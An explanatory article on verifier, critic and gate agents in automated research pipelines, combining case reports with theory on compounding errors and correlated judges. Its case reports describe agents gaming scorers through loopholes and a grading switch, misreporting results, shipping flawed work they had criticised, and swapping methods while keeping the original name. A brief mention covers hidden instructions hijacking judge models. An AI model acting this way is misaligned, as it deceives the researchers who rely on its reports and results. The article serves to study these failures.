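# Verifier and critic agents in automated research: checking process, outcome, correctness and contribution

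## The stages of automated research and the four kinds of check

Automated research is the use of AI systems to carry a scientific project from choosing a question to finishing a paper. Most such systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on text that can write both prose and code. An agent is a model given a goal and tools, so that it can search the web, edit files or run programs and choose its own next action. A research pipeline is a chain of agents, each working from the previous one's output. The AI Scientist, a well-known example from the company Sakana AI, proposes an idea, codes and runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and then reviews it.

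A pipeline can produce a paper whose result is false, or a sound paper that nobody needed. Builders therefore add programs and models to inspect the work along the way. *AI for Science*, the abstract of a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, warns that the ability to generate scientific output is growing faster than the ability to verify it, and that the volume increasingly exceeds what people can review by hand.

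### What each stage hands on

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline simple enough to serve as a template. Six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, exchange files through one shared folder per project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the code and drafts the paper.

The first file holds the idea, which an agent makes by combining insights from two published papers. The danger is that the idea is old. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Scientist presented micro-batching, a standard technique in training neural networks, as a new contribution, because its keyword search did not connect different names for the same thing.

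A second agent turns the idea into hypotheses, each with a claim, datasets, metrics and baselines (the existing methods the new one has to beat). Automated checks at this stage tend to test the form of a hypothesis. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed automated research systems, mainly in AI and machine learning, in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They observe that a hypothesis can be specific, measurable and falsifiable in principle even if the agent has not identified the comparison that would settle it.

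The next stage is the plan, a list of instructions for the coding agent. If the plan changes the method, the dataset and a setting at once, it is impossible to tell at any later stage which change produced the gain. The plan may also call for only one run when random variation between runs is larger than the expected effect. Ding and colleagues count confounded comparisons and underpowered designs among the faults that current systems check least.

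The coding agent passes on programs that may no longer match the plan. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, training hit its time limits with 1% of the steps complete, and the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, more familiar method. The run stage then produces result files and logs. A run may stop early, or finish in a test mode on a small sample. The model may also write out a plausible tool result without calling the tool.

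Analysis turns result files into findings, and the risk at this stage is selection. An agent that tries many random seeds or metrics and keeps the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking. Ding and colleagues point out that a typical pipeline doesn't record the comparisons it discards.

The writing stage, which produces the manuscript, can introduce invented or irrelevant citations and descriptions of experiments that never took place. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from the AI Scientist in which the plan called for cross-validation (testing on successive held-out portions of the data) at several values of a parameter. Later edits to the code left effectively one value, but the paper still described the wider evaluation.

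In the last stage, a reviewer agent reads the draft and returns scores and objections. It often sees only the material that the writer saw. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a reviewer in this position can confirm that the paper is internally consistent and still miss that the whole project answered the wrong question. This is the end point of an error cascade, in which one early error spreads into later stages that build on it. If the plan gets the objective wrong, careful coding and clear writing make the mistake harder to see without repairing the study.

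### Verifiers, critics and gates

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a piece of work passes a stated check. A critic lists faults in the work and sends it back for revision. One model can do both jobs. A gate is a point between two stages where work must pass a check before it moves on. Without a gate, work can move on even if the critic's objections haven't been addressed.

Trehan and Chopra, who recommend verification at every stage, built a gate after the experiments. An evaluation agent checked whether each experiment had implemented its hypothesis faithfully and whether the statistics were valid. When an experiment failed, a revision agent chose whether to revise the idea, revise the hypotheses or ask another language model for feedback. The gate was meant to be automatic, but the revision agent seldom ran because the human researchers stopped most failed experiments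 themselves.

How a check reaches its verdict matters as much as its place in the chain. A rule-based check applies a fixed procedure, such as a script that compares the accuracy in the paper with the accuracy in the log or looks up each reference in a database. It gives the same answer every time and is unaffected by flattery, but it covers only what its author thought to specify. A check by model judgement uses a language model to answer a question such as "does this experiment test the hypothesis?" It covers far more, but it introduces the model's own errors and preferences. The two are commonly combined. For example, a model may write a test that a computer then runs, which makes the verdict mechanical but still dependent on the model's opinion of what to test.

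Either sort of verifier can pass faulty work (false acceptance) or block good work (false rejection). False acceptance is usually more dangerous in a pipeline, because every later stage uses the accepted file without checking it again.

### Four kinds of check

Checks can be classified by what they examine and by the standard they apply. Process verification examines how a result was produced, including the plan, code, logs and intermediate steps. Outcome verification examines the result itself, which may be a number, a claim or the whole paper. A correctness check tests whether the work is true, valid and carried out as described. A contribution check assesses whether work assumed to be correct is new and worth knowing.

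A check can examine the process or the outcome of research, and it can assess correctness or contribution, which gives four kinds of check. Reading the training log to see whether the planned experiment actually ran checks the process for correctness. Re-running the experiment and comparing the final number checks the outcome for correctness. Asking, before any code exists, whether the plan could answer a worthwhile question checks the process for contribution, and a referee who judges the novelty of the finished paper checks the outcome for contribution. The boundary between process and outcome depends on which stage is being considered, since the code is the outcome of the coding stage and part of the process behind the paper. Here "outcome" means the final result and the paper that reports it.

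An invented project makes the differences concrete. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. A schedule changes that rate as training proceeds. Suppose a pipeline proposes a new schedule and writes a paper claiming that it raises accuracy on an image-recognition test from 76% to 77%. Now imagine six versions of the project, each with one fault:

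- An earlier paper described the same schedule under another name.
- The script that prepares data for the new schedule mixes test images into the training set, while the baseline trains without them.
- The schedule should advance once per pass through the data, but a bug advances it after every small batch, so the network trained under a different schedule from the one in the paper.
- Twenty runs that differ only in their random seed average 76.1%, and the paper reports the best of them, 77%, as typical.
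- The section on earlier work cites a paper that does not exist.
- The result is true but trivial, because the only baseline is a constant learning rate, which almost any sensible schedule beats.

| Fault, and the stage where it enters | Process, for correctness | Outcome, for correctness | Process, for contribution | Outcome, for contribution | First chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
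| Idea already published (idea) | No | No | Yes, by literature search before coding | Yes, by literature search at review | Idea |
| Test data in the training set (code) | Yes, by inspecting the data split | Only with fresh test data | No | No | Code |
| Bug in the schedule (code) | Yes, by a test of the code or from the log | Only by rebuilding the method from the paper | No | No | Code |
| Best of twenty runs (analysis) | Yes, by counting the runs in the log | Only with new random seeds | No | No | Analysis |
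| Invented citation (writing) | Yes, if the search log is complete | Yes, by looking up the reference | No | Only by accident | Writing |
| True but trivial result (hypothesis) | No | No | Yes, by asking what the comparison could teach | Yes, by expert reading | Hypothesis |

Re-running the experiment with the same code, data and seed is a weak check because it produces 77% again whether the original result came from leaked test images, a bug or a lucky run. To expose these faults, an outcome check needs new test images for the leak, a fresh implementation for the bug, and new seeds for the lucky run.

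Process checks have the opposite weakness because they depend on the trace, the record of the agent's actions, tool outputs, code versions and logs. If the agent deleted nineteen of the twenty runs, the log would show one legitimate-looking run and the check would pass, though running the experiment with new seeds would still bring the average back towards 76.1%. Ding and colleagues note more generally that a step taken outside the instrumented software leaves no entry in such records. Neither kind of correctness check therefore makes the other redundant. However, neither detects the first and last faults in the table, so even a perfect correctness checker at every stage would let both papers through.

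Checking contribution at the idea stage is much cheaper than checking it at review, because a search can find the earlier paper before anyone has paid for twenty training runs. But the early check can't take the results into account, and an unremarkable plan sometimes gives a surprising result.

Rasheed and colleagues describe a real case similar to the invented one, in which an AI Scientist project set out to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. Its new training schedule increased both accuracy and computation, yet the manuscript still claimed improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The code had run and the measurements existed, but the metric did not match the objective. A process check could have tested for this by comparing the stated aim with the reported figures.

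### The ladder of verification signals

The table shows what a check can catch if it works. How far to trust a pass depends on what the verdict is based on, and Ding and colleagues rank the possibilities on a ladder of eight tiers. Their criteria are soundness (whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether the agent can obtain a pass without earning it). The examples on the right apply the ladder to the learning-rate project.

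| Tier | Verification signal | In the learning-rate project |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | A machine-checked proof that training converges under the schedule, for a simplified problem |
| II | Executable tests and rewards for individual steps | A test that the code produces the planned rate at each point; accuracy on held-out images |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Metered electricity use during training |
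| IV | Grounding in cited sources | Each reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | A trained scoring model rates the experiment |
| VI | Human expert judgement | A specialist in optimisation reads the paper |
| VII | Agreement among agents, or logs alone | Several agents debate the paper and approve it |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | The writing model scores its own draft |

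The strongest check is the proof assistant, a program such as Lean that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Persuasive writing cannot get a wrong proof past it. However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If an agent translated the informal claim badly, the program certifies a different theorem from the one intended.

Executable tests do not guarantee truth, but they remain largely independent. A passing test shows that the program behaves as required on that input, though a wrong mechanism can still produce a correct number. Physical measurement is also limited to what the instrument can detect. Source grounding is weaker still, because a conclusion can be wrong even when it cites a real source and quotes it accurately.

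Ding and colleagues rank a human expert below a software test because they order checks by independence and resistance to manipulation, not by the prestige or difficulty of the research field. A paper can mislead an expert, and hidden instructions in a manuscript can hijack a model acting as judge. At the lowest rank, the judge may be the same model that wrote the paper. Such judges tend to favour their own text, so a pipeline that revises until its own score rises may improve the prose without changing the result.

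This order is convincing at both ends but less so in the middle. A learned verifier is itself a model, and much of the work that the survey places in tier V is about stopping agents from exploiting it. A specialist who re-derives the result by hand would often be a better check, but is ranked one tier lower. The order is most useful as a rough guide to how easily a check fails under pressure.

The tiers also apply to individual checks, not to whole systems. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs telescopes. Follow-up observations test its decision about where to point, which is a tier III signal, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum. They warn that the well-checked claim lends credibility to the unchecked one beside it. Process verification likewise falls into more than one tier. A reasoning step that a computer executes belongs in tier II, and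 a step that a trained model scores belongs in tier V.

The upper tiers offer very little for checking contribution. A proof assistant accepts trivial theorems as readily as deep ones. The survey describes this problem in automated mathematics, where a program can search a table of known objects for counterexamples to a conjecture, but people still have to decide whether a conjecture that survives is interesting. Some benchmarks withhold recent papers and score whether an agent arrives at the same findings. This makes part of the contribution check mechanical, but only for ideas that humans have already had. An expert or a model has to judge the worth of a new idea, and both kinds of judgement are in the lower half of the ladder.

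### Where in the pipeline the checks are strong

Ding and colleagues find that the available checks are strongest at coding and execution and weakest at ideation and review. At the idea stage, the claim is about something not yet known, so the usual check is an opinion about novelty. At coding and execution, a checker can run the code or compare a result with a held-out number. At review, the checks are weaker again because one language model often judges another's output.

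The same weakness appears in systems that feed their results back into the next round of work. Of the nine the survey examined, only CAMEO, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents, used an outside physical measurement to choose the next experiment. Writing does not quite fit the arch, because checking citations is feasible in principle but still unreliable in practice.

This is a qualitative reading of the literature. Nobody has measured all the stages on one scale, and even the middle stages, where checking is strong, have a gap. Tests work well in ordinary software because the programmer knows the right answer beforehand. In a research experiment nobody does, so tests can show that the code runs, and perhaps that it follows the plan, but not that it computes what the paper claims. The plan settles the experiment's design before any code runs, and Ding and colleagues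 describe independent checks for confounds at that stage as close to absent.

In the learning-rate project, the bug and the leaked test images occur at stages that have good checks. The republished idea and the trivial result occur at the ends of the pipeline, where checks are weak, and no correctness check can catch either of them. A team that adds verifiers where verification is easiest will mostly strengthen the part of the pipeline that was already strongest.

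Evidence on whether such checks work comes in several forms, each with limits. Case reports show that a fault occurs and how it spreads, but a handful of projects cannot establish how often. Theory can derive how errors accumulate over many stages if its assumptions hold, but real agents that share a model may well make the same mistakes. Controlled experiments, including ablations that remove one component, can attribute a gain to a particular checker, though usually on problems with known answers. Researchers can also plant an error and trace it, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make unprompted. Builders' reports cover whole working systems, but the builders have an interest in their success. Auditing a paper against its code and logs can expose false claims if those materials survive, but it reveals little about whether the work was worth doing. Reproduction tests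 whether a result can be obtained again, and a result built on leaked data may pass that test too. Blind judgements by experts come closest to measuring contribution, although they measure opinion at the time of reading.

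## Case reports from teams that ran research agents

Trehan and Chopra advised putting a verifier at every stage after their own pipeline failed on three of four projects. They had started from more than 135 machine-learning papers and taken four of their agent's ideas as far as experiments. The remaining project became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

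That paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model past its safety training. The agents sampled several answers to each prompt and treated wide disagreement among them as a sign of attack. The method missed between 85% and 98% of jailbreaks. A revision agent then changed the question from whether the method works to why it fails. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words. Two AI reviewers and a human expert each scored the paper 4, a borderline accept. A third AI reviewer gave it 6, a strong accept, and found no significant weakness. The human expert pointed out that the team had borrowed the method and compared it mostly with simple alternatives.

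Across the four projects Trehan and Chopra saw six kinds of failure:

- The models fell back on defaults from their training data. In one project the coding agent kept returning to an abandoned software library for the card game Hanabi, even after instructions to use a replacement.
- Implementations drifted. When the planned method was slow or hard to build, the agent swapped in a simpler one.
- Agents lost track of earlier decisions in long projects. The coding agent made up its own settings when it should have read them from the plan.
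- Agents declared success too readily. Claude Code would call a piece of work the first ever in its area regardless of the results.
- They lacked practical knowledge of the field. One project went on to test its hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below published figures.
- They had poor scientific taste, meaning a weak sense of which experiments are worth running. One test was too easy to tell two methods apart, and the agent ran it with a single random seed.

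### From a timeout to a different experiment

In the project where Claude Code rewrote its script after hitting the time limits, these faults reinforced each other. The project aimed to train a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how its environment will change so that a planner can evaluate actions without taking them. The model would allow for chance and be trained together with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions, so that mistakes in planning would improve the model's predictions.

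A specialist who helped write one of the two source papers thought the research gap was real but warned that the method would need a lot of compute and be hard to debug. A second specialist agreed. Neither the hypothesis nor the plan addressed the warning. The agents recommended the project with a budget of one GPU for six hours and a search-depth setting of 50,000.

The planner's code handled one state at a time, but the training loop sent it whole batches. This multiplied the work by the batch size, and the job hit the cloud service's time limits when training had barely begun. Claude Code treated the slowness as a fault in the method, though it could have repaired the batching or worked around the limits. It removed the tree search and rewrote the script as an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another scores them. The new script produced results,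 still under the original method's name.

An evaluation agent caught the substitution after the experiment had already run. It called the name a misnomer and the switch a significant deviation from the hypothesis, but judged the switch pragmatic and technically sound and asked only for clear documentation.

Fixing the code would not have saved the project anyway. The test was FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the player must avoid holes in the ice, and both the new method and its baseline avoided the holes almost perfectly. The evaluation agent noticed this too, but again only after the run. The problem began with the hypothesis, which was too simple to teach anything. The models had reflected on the hypothesis at that stage but did not notice this.

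A second world-model project failed through a longer chain of errors. A phrase in the prompt about modern practice led the coding agent to rebuild the baseline, Dreamer, in a different software framework. The rebuilt version received zeros in place of rewards, so the part of the network that predicts rewards had nothing to learn from. Another line of code then cut off the learning signal from the new training objective, which was the point of the project. The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low and declared the comparison invalid. Before any of this, an author of one source paper had told the team that a similar objective was one of the first things they had tried, and that it could lose the fine detail needed for control. The team went ahead despite this contribution check at the idea stage.

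### Advice without a comparison

Trehan and Chopra recommend checking every stage and having evaluators work from raw logs and measurements. They had traced false reports of success to an evaluation agent that relied on summaries from the execution stage. They also recommend making writing code and running it separate tasks, so that a test can come between them.

The team ran no ablation, so their experience motivates this advice but doesn't test it. Too much changed between the failures and the success to tell what made the difference. By the fourth project, the pipeline was generating a set of hypotheses instead of one, and the team had picked the jailbreak idea because it looked feasible, needing data analysis but no complicated new architecture. That project also had fewer checks than planned, because the team cut evaluation to two checkpoints to meet a conference deadline. The easier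 task is a more likely explanation for the success than the reduced verification.

The FrozenLake project shows how a timeout can lead an agent to replace its method. It can't show that an earlier verifier would have prevented this, because that would require running the same project many times, with and without the verifier.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence for checking code before it runs. It describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments on two book-recommendation systems at Amazon. Both systems used AutoResearch, a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training script, runs it and keeps the change if a score improves. On the system that needed more computing, a single run took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

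The team first tried a reviewer agent that described bugs in words and left the coding agent to fix them. The reviewer returned malformed messages 14 times in a row, and the coding agent put the same forbidden file operation back into its script six times before any training finished. The team then replaced the reviewer with a "Code Fixer" that rewrites the script itself before the run. It corrected 14 bugs on its first use. One of them would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than ten hours, and the team had already lost a run of that length to a similar bug.

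A case report comes close to showing that a check prevented a loss from a single bug like this, since the faulty script exists and its consequence is known. It is much weaker evidence about the Code Fixer as a whole, because Chandran and colleagues do not report how many bugs it missed or introduced. On the system with shorter runs, which took 6 to 52 minutes, the team had no such check and let the software undo changes that failed. Their rule is to try to prevent errors if runs are long, but otherwise to reverse them afterward. They acknowledge that the rule is based on two systems, but it is more practical than checking everything.

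### Sound criticism, unchanged plans

A critic can be right and still have no effect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the input data for a model that works on tables has shifted. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time for experiments. The researchers behind the original submissions graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving the personas paper 2 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections.

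A subagent acted as referee, seeing only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its objections matched the human experts', so the agents had been warned of those problems. On the tables paper, the human expert called it a huge leap to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no useful signal exists. The AI referee had written that a null result over six hand-designed statistics could not establish that claim. On the personas paper, both objected to hand-picked traits.

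The agents responded to the reviews mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. After one early rejection, though, the personas agent ran the stronger experiments that the referee had demanded, and a comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. The tables agent ruled out six approaches within its first fourteen hours, settled on a negative result, and did not look for another approach in the 110 hours it had left. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame prioritization, because the reviews listed the fatal objections among many small ones and the agents gave them similar weight.

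The agents could also consult three outside AI reviewing services. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other services and the subagent were far less optimistic. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it in their final reports. A pipeline that collects several opinions therefore needs a rule for combining them, and an agent shouldn't apply that rule to reviews of its own work.

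The team also blocked each agent from writing until it had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent rated its exploration as sufficient. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

Checks of correctness worked better in the same runs. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The papers were reproducible but contributed very little.

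Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and this result doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research. The subagent was also milder than the experts, mostly returning a "weak reject". The experts had their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the papers, and the task did not let the agents give up without submitting something. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw much the same failures, so these are less likely to be a quirk of one model, though there were still only two questions.

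Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and ran each with eight combinations of model and software, for a total of 800 complete runs. A judge agent read the code, data, logs and report from every run and labelled the failures from a list of 45 patterns. It found that in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw when reviewing its own work but delivered the work without fixing it.

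In one of these runs, the agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely trained. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. The problem could have been fixed easily, for example by retraining the network. The agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

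Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could block a report until either the result or the claim changes. This would have stopped the heating paper. It might have done little for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which changed their claims round after round and ended with heavily qualified papers that nobody wanted. This kind of check enforces correctness but cannot send a project back for a better idea.

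Chandran and colleagues built a critic for that purpose. Their "Criticizer" suggests a different direction, in a few sentences, only when the best score has failed to improve by 8% over five experiments. After one stall, it attributed the problem to the input data rather than the model. The coding agent rebuilt the inputs from books that customers had bought together, and within three experiments the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. It later reached 6.90%, compared with 3.79% for the version that engineers had tuned by hand.

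The timing suggests that the critic helped, but the team added its agents one after another over several weeks, so later configurations also had more earlier experiments to build on. The 6.90% figure is the best result from 11 evaluation dates, which averaged 6.18%. This critic could also detect from a number when the work had stalled, which a reviewer of open-ended research cannot do.

### Faults that self-review passes

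Some errors are missing from the list of known flaws. In one run from Fei and colleagues' study, the agent calculated statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. The design had two conditions on one factor and three on another, and the agent's formula counted those six cells twice. The agent reported 23% power, where the standard calculation gives about 8% to 14%. In its self-review, the agent called the power analysis the paper's strongest contribution and chose an interpretation the paper had already hedged as the weakest point.

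Another run used the wrong baseline. The report cited a range of 10 to 100 picomolar for free zinc in healthy cells, but the simulated healthy cell contained 0.46 picomolar. Dividing by that figure produced increases of 640 and 1,300 times in cancer cells. With a baseline in the cited range, the increase would have been roughly 6 to 60 times. The rest of the modelling was competent, so repeating the simulation and the division would have given the same answers. Comparing the baseline with the range cited in the same report would have exposed the error.

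Fei and colleagues argue that this is typical and that the evidence against most false claims is already in the agent's files. In 72.1% of runs, the judge found code that differed from the method described. One report on historical texts described a cross-check against a catalogue of 44 items, but the code contains no such check. A separate model that graded the run's conclusions gave the run full marks because it never compared the report with the code.

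This supports the advice to judge from raw records, as does the team's validation of the judge against human experts on 50 runs. A model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5% of the failures that the experts marked, while the judge agent, with access to all the files, found 80.7%. However, the judge agent also worked through a structured checklist, so the difference can't be attributed to file access alone.

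The percentages should be read with caution. The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. Its instructions required a section on every stage, and an automatic checker sent back analyses that lacked depth, which may have encouraged the judge to find faults. Fei and colleagues also treat one group of patterns, which includes the 82.5% figure, as lower-confidence because it is harder to agree on failures that leave no concrete file. The study shows that agents often failed to act on their own criticism across these tasks and models, but it did not test whether a different arrangement of agents would make this less common.

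### Scores that agents game and scores that are wrong

An automatic score can replace a model's unreliable opinion, but it can miss how an agent got its result. One of Fei and colleagues' tasks asked an agent to search for a setting that reduces errors in a quantum computer. The submitted program contained a real search, but it returned a stored answer unless someone turned on a switch, which was off during grading. The agent described this openly in its code comments, so anyone who read the program would have known, but the score alone didn't show it.

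An agent can also improve its score while producing a useless result. On Amazon's cheaper system, the main score measured how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised it by splitting the catalogue into ever finer groups, until many of the deepest groups held a single book. The team added limits and further measures of usability, but none of the 15 series of experiments met all three criteria. Chandran and colleagues observe that the agent never questioned the metric, and they still rely on people to do so.

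*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one independent researcher built and applied to fourteen problems, mostly in mathematics, quantum information and computing. The researcher assumed that agents would try to game whatever they could read. A protected core program therefore does the scoring, and where a task has hidden data, the agents see only a public score while a private one decides the result. Even so, agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In the second session of a task to find the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, the agents gamed the program that counts the network's parameters.

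In another task, agents searched telescope data for unknown planets, and a program refereed their claims. Ganesan rewrote the referee four times, twice to close loopholes that agents had exploited. The final version accepted none of 80 fake claims. It also rejected 13 of 60 known planet candidates in one test set and 19 of 49 known planets in another, so blocking false claims also meant losing some real ones. One new candidate survived, but Ganesan does not claim that it is a planet.

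In three further runs, the agents also chose the problem and wrote the verifier. The core program tested each verifier on cases with known answers, and a second agent then tried to fool it. At the end, an agent that had never seen the verifier checked the result. In the first run, the agent that chose the problem cited a record of 215 for the size of an error-correcting code, but the auditing agent found a public code of size 223. Without that audit, the system could have rediscovered a known code and announced it as a record. The audit checked contribution at the idea stage, and it worked because an agent could judge novelty in this case by looking up a number.

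In the second run, the system tried to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. The record for 31 inputs was 180 comparisons. The agent that wrote the task entered the score range in the wrong order, so larger networks scored higher. A network of 186 comparisons received a perfect 1.0, while the record received 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would not have reported it, because only the highest-scoring solution reached the final check.

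Every check missed the mistake. The core program confirmed that the verifier counted comparisons correctly but did not test which direction counted as better. The auditing agent read the range as its author had intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed but did not find out why. The run found no network better than the record, so the error did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on an earlier task, and now recommends giving the scorer two known solutions and confirming that the better one scores higher.

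## What theory says about compounding errors and imperfect checkers

Even rare errors add up quickly along a chain of stages. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each right 95% of the time, and one wrong stage spoils the paper. If the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that all ten stages are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A gate after each stage raises this figure, but catching errors is only part of its job. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a gate by four rates. The catch rate c is the share of errors that the gate flags, and the fix rate r is the share of flagged errors that an agent then repairs. The false-alarm rate f is the share of sound work that the gate flags, and the breakage rate b is the share of those false alarms in which a needless correction does damage. If p is the chance that a stage is right without help, the chance that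 it is right after the gate is:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose the gate catches 75% of errors and raises no false alarms. If agents repair every error it catches, each stage is right 98.75% of the time and the whole chain about 88% of the time. If they repair only 60% of the caught errors, the chain is right about 76% of the time with the same verifier. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a low fix rate in this sense, since they often answered sound objections by adding caveats.

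False alarms can eliminate the gain, because at 95% reliability there are nineteen sound stages for every faulty one. If the repair rate stays at 60% but the gate also flags one sound stage in ten, and revision spoils a quarter of those stages, the chain comes out right about 59% of the time, slightly less often than with no gates.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage pipeline for systematic reviews, which collect and pool the published studies on a medical question. They quote the 60% figure and argue that it substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons. People make decisions at five points, where they can correct errors. Many errors don't compound, since a study wrongly dropped during screening is absent from the analysis. The statistics run in R, a conventional programming language, which adds no language-model errors.

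The point about R is correct but makes little difference, because removing one of the ten stages raises 60% only to 63%. The effect of missing studies depends on which ones screening drops. Random omissions make the pooled estimate less precise, but if screening tends to drop studies that found no effect, the estimate is biased even if R computes it correctly. Human correction could make the largest difference, but Lin and Yeh have no validation data and leave open whether human oversight improves or reduces accuracy.

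A chain of stages can succeed more or less often than the independence assumption predicts. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold without that assumption. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time when all the errors fall on the same projects, and 50% when no two errors fall on the same project. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that calls between components in clinical workflows succeeded about 97% of the time, which would give 74% over ten calls if failures were independent. It cautions that the real figure could be lower or higher, because outages can make several calls fail together, while retries and human staff can rescue failed calls.

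The model also treats every error as fatal and of fixed size. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, sketch an alternative in which each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds a new one. After five steps, an error that halves each time is down to 3% of its original size, while one that grows by half each time is more than seven times as large. They offer this as a way to think about the problem and have not measured such factors. In the learning-rate project, one odd training run would have little effect once the analysis averages twenty runs, but a badly trained baseline would distort every comparison.

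*Maat* (2026) describes how errors grow in practice when later agents treat a wrong value as authoritative and build coherent work around it. An error is therefore easiest to see at the first handoff, before any later work agrees with it. This fits the measurements in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), where the first gate caught nearly as many errors as all three gates together.

The risk of failure may not stay constant through a long task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a continuous version of the compounding model, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably falls as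 a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length cannot show that the risk of failure falls as an agent works on a task. If some tasks are riskier than others, the attempts that last longest are mostly on the safer tasks, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. A real decline would be a reason to concentrate checks early in a project, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would not.

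### How much to trust an acceptance

The share of accepted work that is sound depends on both the verifier's accuracy and the share of sound work it receives. Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are sound, and a verifier gives the right verdict 80% of the time on both sound and faulty drafts. It accepts 80 of the sound drafts and 180 of the 900 faulty ones, so only about 31% of the accepted drafts are sound. If half of the original drafts had been sound, 80% of the drafts accepted by the same verifier would be sound.

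A second, equally accurate critic can help if a draft must satisfy both. How much it helps depends on whether the two critics make the same mistakes.

| Critics that must accept the draft | Sound drafts accepted | Faulty drafts accepted | Share of accepted drafts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two critics with identical errors | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two critics whose errors correlate at 0.21 | 67 | 66 | 50% |
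| Two critics with independent errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges in a bank of ten language-model judges. They calculate that the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for averaging n correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives the same result. It also implies that, at that correlation, a bank of any size carries no more information than about five independent judges.

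*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) finds that using a different model as the critic significantly reduces the link between the writer's failures and the critic's. The link doesn't disappear, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different kind of judge may not avoid the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models share errors with another type of judge, called decision models.

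Majority voting can make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Compared with a single verdict, taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by only 2.6%. When voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by the larger factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls. This happened on 61% of the problems, although the average share over all problems barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting raised the average share from 57% to 64%.

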